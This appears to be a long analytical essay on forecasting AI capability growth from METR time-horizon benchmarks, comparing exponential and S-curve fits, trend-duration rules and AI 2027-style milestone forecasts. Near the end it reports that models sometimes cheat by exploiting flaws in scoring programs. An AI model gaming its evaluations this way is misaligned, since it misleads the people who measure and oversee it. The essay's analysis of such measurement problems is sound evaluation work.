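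*METR Time Horizons*, a post written when the new suite appeared, also gives a causal argument for a slowdown. It puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it makes up much of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

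METR, however, found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores. Fithian's objection does not apply to this finding if Anthropic's capability index, like Epoch's, does not use human task times. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the time-horizon trend sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would fall from 130.8 days to 69, and time horizons would reach a working month ten months sooner. But the finding concerns one company, some of whose models are unreleased, and nobody has shown that time horizons across the industry have sped up too.

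### Curves that bend upwards

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes D days and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of its predecessor's time. The doublings then form a geometric series, and infinitely many of them fit into

D + rD + r²D + … = D / (1 − r)

days. Such a horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

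If the first doubling takes D = 130.8 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon reaches a working month in mid-May 2027, about four months earlier than on the exponential, and becomes infinite in June 2029. If each doubling is only 5% shorter, the horizon reaches a working month in early July 2027 and becomes infinite in January 2033. The two curves reach a working month less than two months apart but become infinite three and a half years apart. It is almost impossible to distinguish them using data that stop at 320 minutes.

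METR justifies its choice of an exponential by citing its first paper, which compared it with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. Using newer data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applied item response theory to METR's results and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential horizons), a quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, so it had become hard to choose between them.

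Their forecasts were far apart. At a 50% success rate, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. The levelling curve almost never reached one month. These dates are later than those in the table above, probably because the post uses a calendar month of about 730 hours, which adds two doublings. For a horizon of 125 years, the straight line gave July 2032 and the quadratic December 2029. The post also fitted a curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely differed from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

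A METR researcher replied that the measurements since 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the post's author added the older models, the four shapes still scored about equally. None of the smooth curves fitted the kink in the points around 2024 well.

The data do not settle the shape of the curve, so people argue from theory that growth will accelerate. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual work that people can, so there would presumably be no limit to the length of task it could complete. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. METR also warns that a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project is highly sensitive to the strength of the acceleration, on which there is little data.

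A forecaster who expects AGI by 2035, and believes that AGI means an infinite time horizon, has to expect the curve to bend upwards before 2035. But she has inferred the bend from the date, so the bend is not evidence for the date. To get an early date from the curve, she needs an independent reason to expect the doubling time to shorten, such as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and she needs to know when the shortening starts.

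Another argument for infinity drops the fixed 50% success rate and compares models with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. If a task takes d minutes, METR's fitted curves give its human testers a success rate of σ(2.55 − 0.39 log₂ d) and GPT-5 a success rate of σ(4.1 − 0.58 log₂ d). GPT-5 does better on short tasks, but its success falls off faster, and the curves cross at about four and a half hours. That crossing point is its human-relative horizon. In general, a model with intercept a and slope b matches people with intercept a′ and slope b′ when

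log₂ d = (a − a′) / (b − b′).

As the model's slope approaches the human one, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. Successive models' slopes have tended to flatten, though unevenly, so the horizon could become infinite fairly soon. A hyperbola fitted to models up to late 2025 put the date around the middle of 2026.

Opus 4.5 shows how fragile this measure is. Its slope was so close to the human one that its horizon came out at 444 billion minutes. METR's testers had a fitted success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks, and METR doubts that their incentives were strong enough. If better-motivated people succeeded on half of those tasks, the same model's horizon would be 36 minutes. Even an infinite value on this measure would show only that a model fails no more often than METR's testers at any task length. The fitted human curve gives those testers only about a 7% chance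 on a task of one working month, so a model could match them at every length and still be far from a 50% horizon of 167 hours.

### The February 2026 S-curve

An S-curve starts out almost exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. A logistic curve with ceiling L falls below the matching exponential by the fraction h/L, where h is the current horizon. If the ceiling were 100 hours, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be only 5% below the exponential, while METR's measurement of it is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. So a curve that never reaches a working month could fit the data just as well as one that passes it in 2027. METR declines to fit a logistic partly because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that the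 ceiling is far away.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case for a ceiling close by. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's results for 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They first fitted a single logistic curve,

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling. METR had reported an inflection point far in the future. Theirs was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its final height at the inflection. The best model available on that date, o3, had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's older suite, so the fit implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

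The early date is largely due to how they measured errors. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues used squared errors in minutes. If a curve gives 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, and 180 minutes for a model whose horizon is 160, the squared errors in minutes are 25 and 400, so the second miss counts 16 times as much. In doublings, the misses are 1 and 0.17, so after squaring the first counts about 35 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Their horizons had risen by roughly equal numbers of minutes since late 2024, so the fit placed them near the middle of the logistic curve, where it is nearly straight.

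The S-curve's mean squared error, measured in minutes, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit this comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve was never meant to minimise that error. They also tested each curve on the same points they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

Their second model splits ability into two components:

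h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

The base component represents what a model can do without extended reasoning. The reasoning component applies only to models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. Both components grow with release date, and Ge and colleagues tried modeling this growth with logistic, exponential and flexible spline curves. The logistic curve had the smallest error, 204, compared with 512 for the spline and 2,875 for the exponential. But the exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as the special case in which reasoning adds nothing, so its much larger error must come partly from the fitting method, which matched passes and failures on individual tasks instead of horizons in minutes.

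They also prove that a product of k logistic curves, with inflection points evenly spaced in time, grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection, where x is time. Growth slows as each curve levels off, and the product is flat after the last inflection. An apparent exponential could therefore be a series of separate advances, each taking over as the previous one runs out, and it would last only as long as new advances kept arriving. In their fit, base ability reaches its inflection on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off.

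Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own." They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Treating their curves as confident predictions would be unfair, but later measurements can still test them.

In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which came after the last model in the preprint's data. That estimate was already above the ceiling implied by the single S-curve, although its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6. Its corrected horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and the stricter analyses that reduce it to seven or eight hours still put it at about twice the ceiling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that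 its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Those results rule out the single S-curve as a description of 2026. They are a weaker test of the two-part model, which predicted that growth would level off only from the summer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America reported that the update showed continued exponential growth, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. Growth may still depend on new breakthroughs, and nobody knows whether the next one will arrive in time.

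### A rule for trends of unknown cause

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Other entries include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too soon, and yearly solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed installations no longer accelerating. A list of failures can't show how often people are right to predict a slowdown. Alexander also describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

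He thinks the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't, he proposes Lindy's Law, a rule that uses only the trend's age. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total, and suppose the present is a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The chance of that is

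T / (T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance falls to one half when t equals T, so the median forecast is another seven years. Alexander says that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, but this holds only for the median. The mean is infinite because very long continuations are likely enough under the rule.

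The result depends on the start date chosen for the trend, which Alexander concedes is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began in 2017, the chance that it ends within two years is 18%. If only the faster growth since the start of 2024 counts, the chance is about 46%. In the working-month example, the slow trend was almost seven years old when Opus 4.5 came out and has to last another 32 months, and the rule gives it a 72% chance of doing so. The fast trend has to last only another 14 months, but its chance is lower, at about 61%, because it was not quite two years old.

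The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask whether a trend will last when it has become famous or expensive, or when it seems to be in trouble, and each of these could be more common late in a trend's life. An old trend is also not necessarily more durable than a young one. If some outside event had a constant 10% chance each year of ending the trend, the chance that it would end within two years would be 19% whether the trend was one year old or fifty.

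The rule doesn't indicate whether a trend in AI capabilities will end because progress stalls or because it speeds up, so the 22% is not the chance of a plateau. Part of it is the chance of faster progress, which is a reason for more concern if someone is worried about the working month arriving early. The rule is mainly useful for challenging people who predict an imminent slowdown without offering a mechanism, since they ought to explain why they expect it this year. As Alexander says, forecasters who know something about data-centre construction or research budgets have better evidence than the trend's age.

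### Errors in forecasts of other technologies

Lindy's Law gives the odds that a trend will continue, but not how large a forecast's error will be if it does. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how to estimate that error and tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock with a typical size (standard deviation) of K. The shocks add up, so the best forecast starts from the latest value and continues at the average past rate. The working-month example does this by starting from Opus 4.5 instead of the fitted line. An ordinary trend line treats shocks as temporary, which implies that the next value will fall back near the line.

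The error of such a forecast has two sources. Over τ years, the future shocks add up to a variance of τK². The forecaster also has to estimate μ, and if she averages the last m yearly changes, her estimate has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies the estimate by τ to make the forecast, which multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a typical error of

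K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The table compares six years of data with two, as multiples of K.

| Years ahead (τ) | Six years of data (m = 6) | Two years of data (m = 2) | Extra error with two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 13% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.74 | 29% |
| 6 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 41% |

Fitting to a short window adds little error to a one-year forecast, because most of that error comes from next year's shock, which past data can't reveal. Further ahead, an error in the estimated growth rate accumulates, so the longer record gives clearly better forecasts. This assumes that the growth rate, μ, has stayed the same. If it changed in 2024, the four extra years would pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies.

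The simple formula also assumes that the forecaster knows K, but she normally has to estimate it from the same m changes. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With six yearly changes, this raises the typical error by 29%. The expression doesn't work with two, since it requires m to be greater than 3. A forecaster can still draw a trend from two yearly changes, but she will have almost no idea how far results may stray from it.

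Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. From each possible starting year, they used the last five yearly changes to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which the simple version of the formula leaves out. Longer windows gave smaller errors, up to 16 years, the longest in their main comparison. At the longest ranges, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

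These results are encouraging for extrapolation, and they include trends that broke. But the selection of technologies was favourable, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop.

Plotting a trend against a different horizontal axis may not provide an independent check on the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If AI trends behave the same way, agreement between forecasts based on date and on training compute should add little confidence.

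Applying the formula to time horizons requires a value for K. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, with both in natural logarithms. A doubling every 196.5 days is a yearly rate of 1.29. That is faster than any technology in their set, including DNA sequencing at 0.84, so using the line here means extrapolating it. The line gives a K of about 1, or 1.4 doublings a year. With six years of data, the typical error for a forecast over the 2.7 years from Opus 4.5 to late July 2028 is 2.8 doublings, or about 18 months in either direction. The fast trend's date of February 2027 is just inside that range.

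An error of eighteen months may be too large. METR's exponential has an R² of 0.98, which suggests smaller shocks than the line implies, although any steadily rising series tends to produce a high R². If K were half as large, the error would be nine months, and February 2027 would be almost two typical errors away from July 2028. The fast growth since 2024 could easily be chance if the larger K is right, but it looks more like a real acceleration if the smaller one is. Six or seven years of data are not enough to tell which value is right.

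## From a benchmark level to a real-world milestone

A time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, is a milestone only if something in the world changes when models reach it. METR chose that figure in 2025 for two reasons, which are quoted by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is that, according to the researcher Richard Ngo, an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would be able to write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon could perhaps learn the background to a job as they do. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a measurement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose a working year instead.

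A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the higher threshold adds

log₂(2,000 / 167) ≈ 3.6

doublings, or 15 months at 130.8 days each. The table extends the earlier example, which starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, to one year and to ten.

| Threshold at 50% success | Doubling every 196.5 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
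| One year (2,000 hours) | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | April 2032 | February 2030 | October 2028 |

At the middle doubling time, requiring a ten-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon makes the forecast date 29 months later. The choice of doubling time changes the date for a one-month horizon by less than that.

The threshold also includes a success rate. If 80% horizons stay about a tenth as long as 50% horizons, as with Claude Opus 4.6, AI will reach 80% success on month-long tasks 3.4 doublings after it reaches 50%, or more than 14 months later at the middle rate. A month of work at 80% success is then almost as demanding a threshold as a year of work at 50%.

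### How AI 2027 dated the superhuman coder

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first milestone, the "superhuman coder", would arrive. An AI company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

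Jurkovic and Lifland's first method extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and doubling every 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long the horizon must be to reach the milestone. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland guessed that six months would be enough if the tasks were real ones, timed on the best people working with strong incentives. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks come with unusually clear feedback and the people METR timed were competent newcomers rather than top experts.

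The two medians are 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at their doubling time. Lifland's interval covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years. Yet both got a median date of 2027 from this method.

They got similar dates partly because each gave a 40% to 45% chance to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings from 15 minutes, which take 29 months. Lifland's is just over 16 doublings, which take 37 months, and infinitely many doublings take 45. The disagreement of 28 months has shrunk to less than eight. They also assumed that AI would speed up its own development along the way, which brings both dates closer still. Someone who rejects their threshold but accepts their curve will therefore end up with nearly the same forecast.

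### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, and estimates when a model will do as well on them as the best humans. It then lists what such a model would still lack and adds up the time needed to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the median size of each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

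| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same method, so the gap of four or five years between FutureSearch and the other two comes from differences in judgement.

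Lifland's estimate of three months for large codebases is an example of that judgement. The relevant files would contain 25 times as much code, which he guessed was equivalent to making the whole task four times larger. That is two doublings, and he allowed three months for each. He then halved the total to three months, because he expected models to improve faster on code size if nothing else about the task got harder. He set the interval by multiplying and dividing that estimate by six. Each step is reasonable, but no experiment supports the result.

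The largest disagreement, measured in months, is about working without tests or clear instructions. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Many research projects have no score to check, so RE-Bench results may be a poor guide to how well the agents would do on those projects.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once models have crossed the old ones. A reply accepts the warning, since people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but adds that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. The row for anything not on the list is meant to cover such surprises, and its estimates range from 3 to 14.7 months.

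### The critique and the later models

A computational physicist who read the code in mid-2025 found that some of the published analysis had no effect on the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, which put saturation in 2026, but the simulation used date ranges they had chosen by hand. The accelerating curve also reached infinity after the same number of months whatever the starting horizon. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The formula for AI's contribution to research, when the critic ran it backwards, implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, however, estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

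Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 bounty and corrected several mistakes. They defended using judgement, arguing that nobody has data on many of the important factors and that leaving those factors out would make the forecast worse. On the nanosecond test, Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the chance of acceleration, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. That is a fair answer about nanoseconds, but it also confirms that the simulation could not correct a poor guess about acceleration, and that guess largely determined the date.

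In May 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. The biggest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort. In December, he and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the code. In their example, the code multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 3.06 halfway to the milestone, when it should have used 1.87. The bug had changed the median by about nine months.

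The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods that month. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2032, later than the previous 2027 to 2028. The group attributed most of the change to a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and said this had affected its views more than new evidence had. The new model also has a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By that update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon results.

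The threshold remained a guess throughout. In its next update, the AI Futures Project called it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. If uplift is U today, the milestone requires U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

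D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 for the milestone and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the required uplift is therefore much less of a problem than uncertainty about a time horizon that could be six weeks or ten years.

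However, today's uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months if today's uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4. Much of the uncertainty in the new method is therefore about where the curve starts, rather than where it ends.

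The group also extrapolates from company revenue, again using a guessed threshold. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people who had not seen the other forecasts had chosen the parameters.

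### Tests and real work

METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19%, shows how hard it is to predict uplift from a time horizon. The best models had time horizons of about one hour at the time of the trial, and more than five hours by the end of 2025. A later METR study found a modest uplift, which the AI Futures Project summarises as 1.04 to 1.2.

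That comparison probably understates the improvement. METR (2026) believes that the second study missed many of the most active AI users. Developers who expect AI to help them a lot give up more by joining a study that requires them to do some tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Some participants said that when they could use AI agents, they chose different kinds of tasks that suited the tools. As the tools improve, these problems get worse, and a randomized trial of this design becomes less informative to forecasters.

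Without a trial, researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken people. Epoch AI (2026) had language models make this estimate for each day's contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It said the results suggested uplift but weren't causal evidence, because nobody had done the same work without AI.

Code that passes an automatic test may still be unusable. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff reviewed the passing code, none was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality, which an experienced developer would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to fix. In a larger METR comparison in 2026, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests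 of SWE-bench Verified. Half an hour of repairs only reduces the time saved when the milestone is something like making engineers faster, but code that needs human repair doesn't meet a milestone such as replacing them.

Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15 of them. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks.

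Jurkovic converted this difference into a delay. On tasks of under an hour, the best models in February 2025 succeeded on messier tasks about as often as the best models 15 months earlier had on tidier ones. On longer tasks the delay was seven months. If the delay is constant, a forecaster can add it to her forecast date. But producing a research paper is messier than any task in the data, so she would be extrapolating to messier tasks as well as to later dates.

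Outside software, the differences are larger. In 2025, METR compared several fields and found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though both were growing at about the same rate. At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have 50% horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. A model's horizon can therefore be minutes, hours or years depending on the tasks, so a threshold means little unless the forecaster specifies which tasks it covers.

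### Which way the gap runs

Most of this evidence supports METR's view that benchmark results overstate practical ability. If they do, using them to rule out a milestone would be cautious.

Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason to doubt this in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Several people can hardly share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. They can divide a day's work with some difficulty, and a month's work quite easily. Projects that take years are nearly always collections of smaller tasks, much as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred 30-second tasks. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project of any size by dividing it among the others. Cotra also points out that agents did better than their measured time horizons suggested when they wrote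 a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

Splitting a 2,000-hour project into 25 pieces of 80 hours lowers the threshold by 4.6 doublings, or 20 months at 130.8 days per doubling. This assumes that agents complete the pieces consistently. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each piece, and one failure ruins the project, its chance of finishing is about 0.4%. To have an even chance, it needs a success rate of more than 97% per piece. If agents can recognise a failed piece and try again, a 50% success rate is enough, and they need about 50 attempts on average. Splitting therefore helps most where checking is easy, as in the tasks for which Redwood Research expects such long horizons.

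Cotra doubts that splitting will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months. The longest indivisible task would then be a third of the project's length, which lowers the threshold by only 1.6 doublings. But she thinks splitting might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do.

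A colleague of hers suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but a team would finish longer tasks much faster. If team time is the better measure, time horizons measured in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially, even if the models' underlying ability isn't accelerating.

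Kokotajlo goes further and argues, according to the AI Futures Project, that an Automated Coder could start out unable to handle the longest tasks, as long as it improved fast enough that its time horizon was always longer than the next task it had to do. Lifland writes that he does not fully understand this reasoning.

METR's case about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is fairly safe from the splitting argument, because it depended on models failing at least half of all 20-hour tasks, and work of that length is hard to divide. A conclusion that models are safe even with a 200-hour horizon would be much more vulnerable to it. Such models could still struggle with messy work, but a forecaster would need evidence from messy work to show this, not just a time horizon measured on tidy tasks.

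### Questions for anyone who proposes a threshold

- **Which tasks does the milestone require?** Evading investigators on the internet is not a long coding task, and no number of hours on METR's suite corresponds to it.
- **Whose time sets the length of a task?** The 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code amounts to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Lifland expects familiarity to matter less on long tasks, since a newcomer has time to learn.
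- **How often may the AI fail, and who will notice?** The answer determines whether the 50% horizon is relevant, and whether the AI can work on a long project in pieces.
- **How much of the work may people still do?** A superhuman coder leaves the choice of experiments to others, and Cotra expects full automation of AI research to require judgement and creativity that models still lack.
- **What would show that the threshold is wrong before models reach it?** Lifland and Jurkovic concede that no existing benchmark could settle their predictions about the gaps. A forecaster can still say what uplift she expects at a 20-hour or 50-hour horizon, and change the threshold if developers report something else.

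## When the tests run out before the milestone

A threshold of one working month is more than five times as long as the longest task in METR's suite, and Lifland's threshold of ten years is more than 600 times as long. Forecasters extrapolate to these thresholds from the results of the newest models. Those results are the least precise, because the strongest models fail the fewest tasks.

To measure a model's time horizon, evaluators need tasks that it passes and, as Lee explains, hard tasks that it fails. If the model passes nearly everything, they learn that its time horizon is long but not how long. They can still use that lower limit to warn that a capability has arrived, but they need an upper limit to rule a milestone out, and only failures can provide one.

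### How many long tasks are enough

METR's suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, though most of those times are only estimates. Only five tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

A rough calculation shows how little five tasks can establish. Suppose that n tasks are about as long as a model's horizon, so that it passes about half of them. The standard error of its log-odds of success is then 2/√n. Dividing by β, the slope of METR's logistic curve, gives the standard error of the natural logarithm of the horizon:

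2 / (β√n).

The table uses the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.595, and gives the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval.

| Tasks near the horizon | As a factor | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 4.3 |
| 14 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 31 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The calculation ignores shorter tasks, which also provide some information, and it treats the slope as known. METR's actual intervals follow a similar pattern. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which came out a week later. Lee gives it as 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours.

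This affects the forecast of when models will reach a working month. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the interval for Opus 4.5 puts the date between early April 2027 and early January 2028, a range of nine months. The interval for Opus 4.6 puts it between late July 2026 and late November 2027, a range of 16 months. The newer model is closer to the milestone, but a forecast that starts from it alone is less certain.

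METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate is more reliable. METR calculates its intervals by resampling its own tasks, so they leave out uncertainty about how a model would do on kinds of long task that aren't in the suite. Metavert quotes METR describing the result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

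METR had estimated this upper end in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the older suite of 170 tasks. It imagined a "composite" agent that does as well on each task as the best real agent did. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR suspected were broken or unfair. METR used these figures as a rough guide to the longest horizons that the suite could legitimately measure.

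No real agent performed that well. The composite benefits from luck, because METR chose the best agent for each task after seeing the results. If ten agents each attempt a task six times, with a 50% chance of passing each time, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them passes five or more times. Some of the composite's successes may also have come from cheating.

The composite's horizon matters for METR's conclusion about the following six months, which relied on a ceiling of 20 hours. The suite could hardly have distinguished a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon. It was adequate for measuring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was under three hours, but much less adequate for checking whether a later model had exceeded 20 hours.

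Small scoring decisions also have large effects near the top of the range. Models sometimes cheat, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR normally counts those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which is half a doubling. In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed only in how METR scored cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider the figures robust.

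The lowest and highest of those values are at least 4.6 doublings apart. If the lowest is right, a working month was still almost 17 months away at 130.8 days per doubling. If the highest is right, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed that milestone. Either value can be defended, because an agent that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done so honestly if cheating had been impossible.

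### Ten imaginary benchmarks

When an analyst runs out of real tasks, their assumptions about harder ones can determine the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, is unusually explicit about this. It measures questions by how long they take a person to answer, and estimates how long a question OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer without first writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT).

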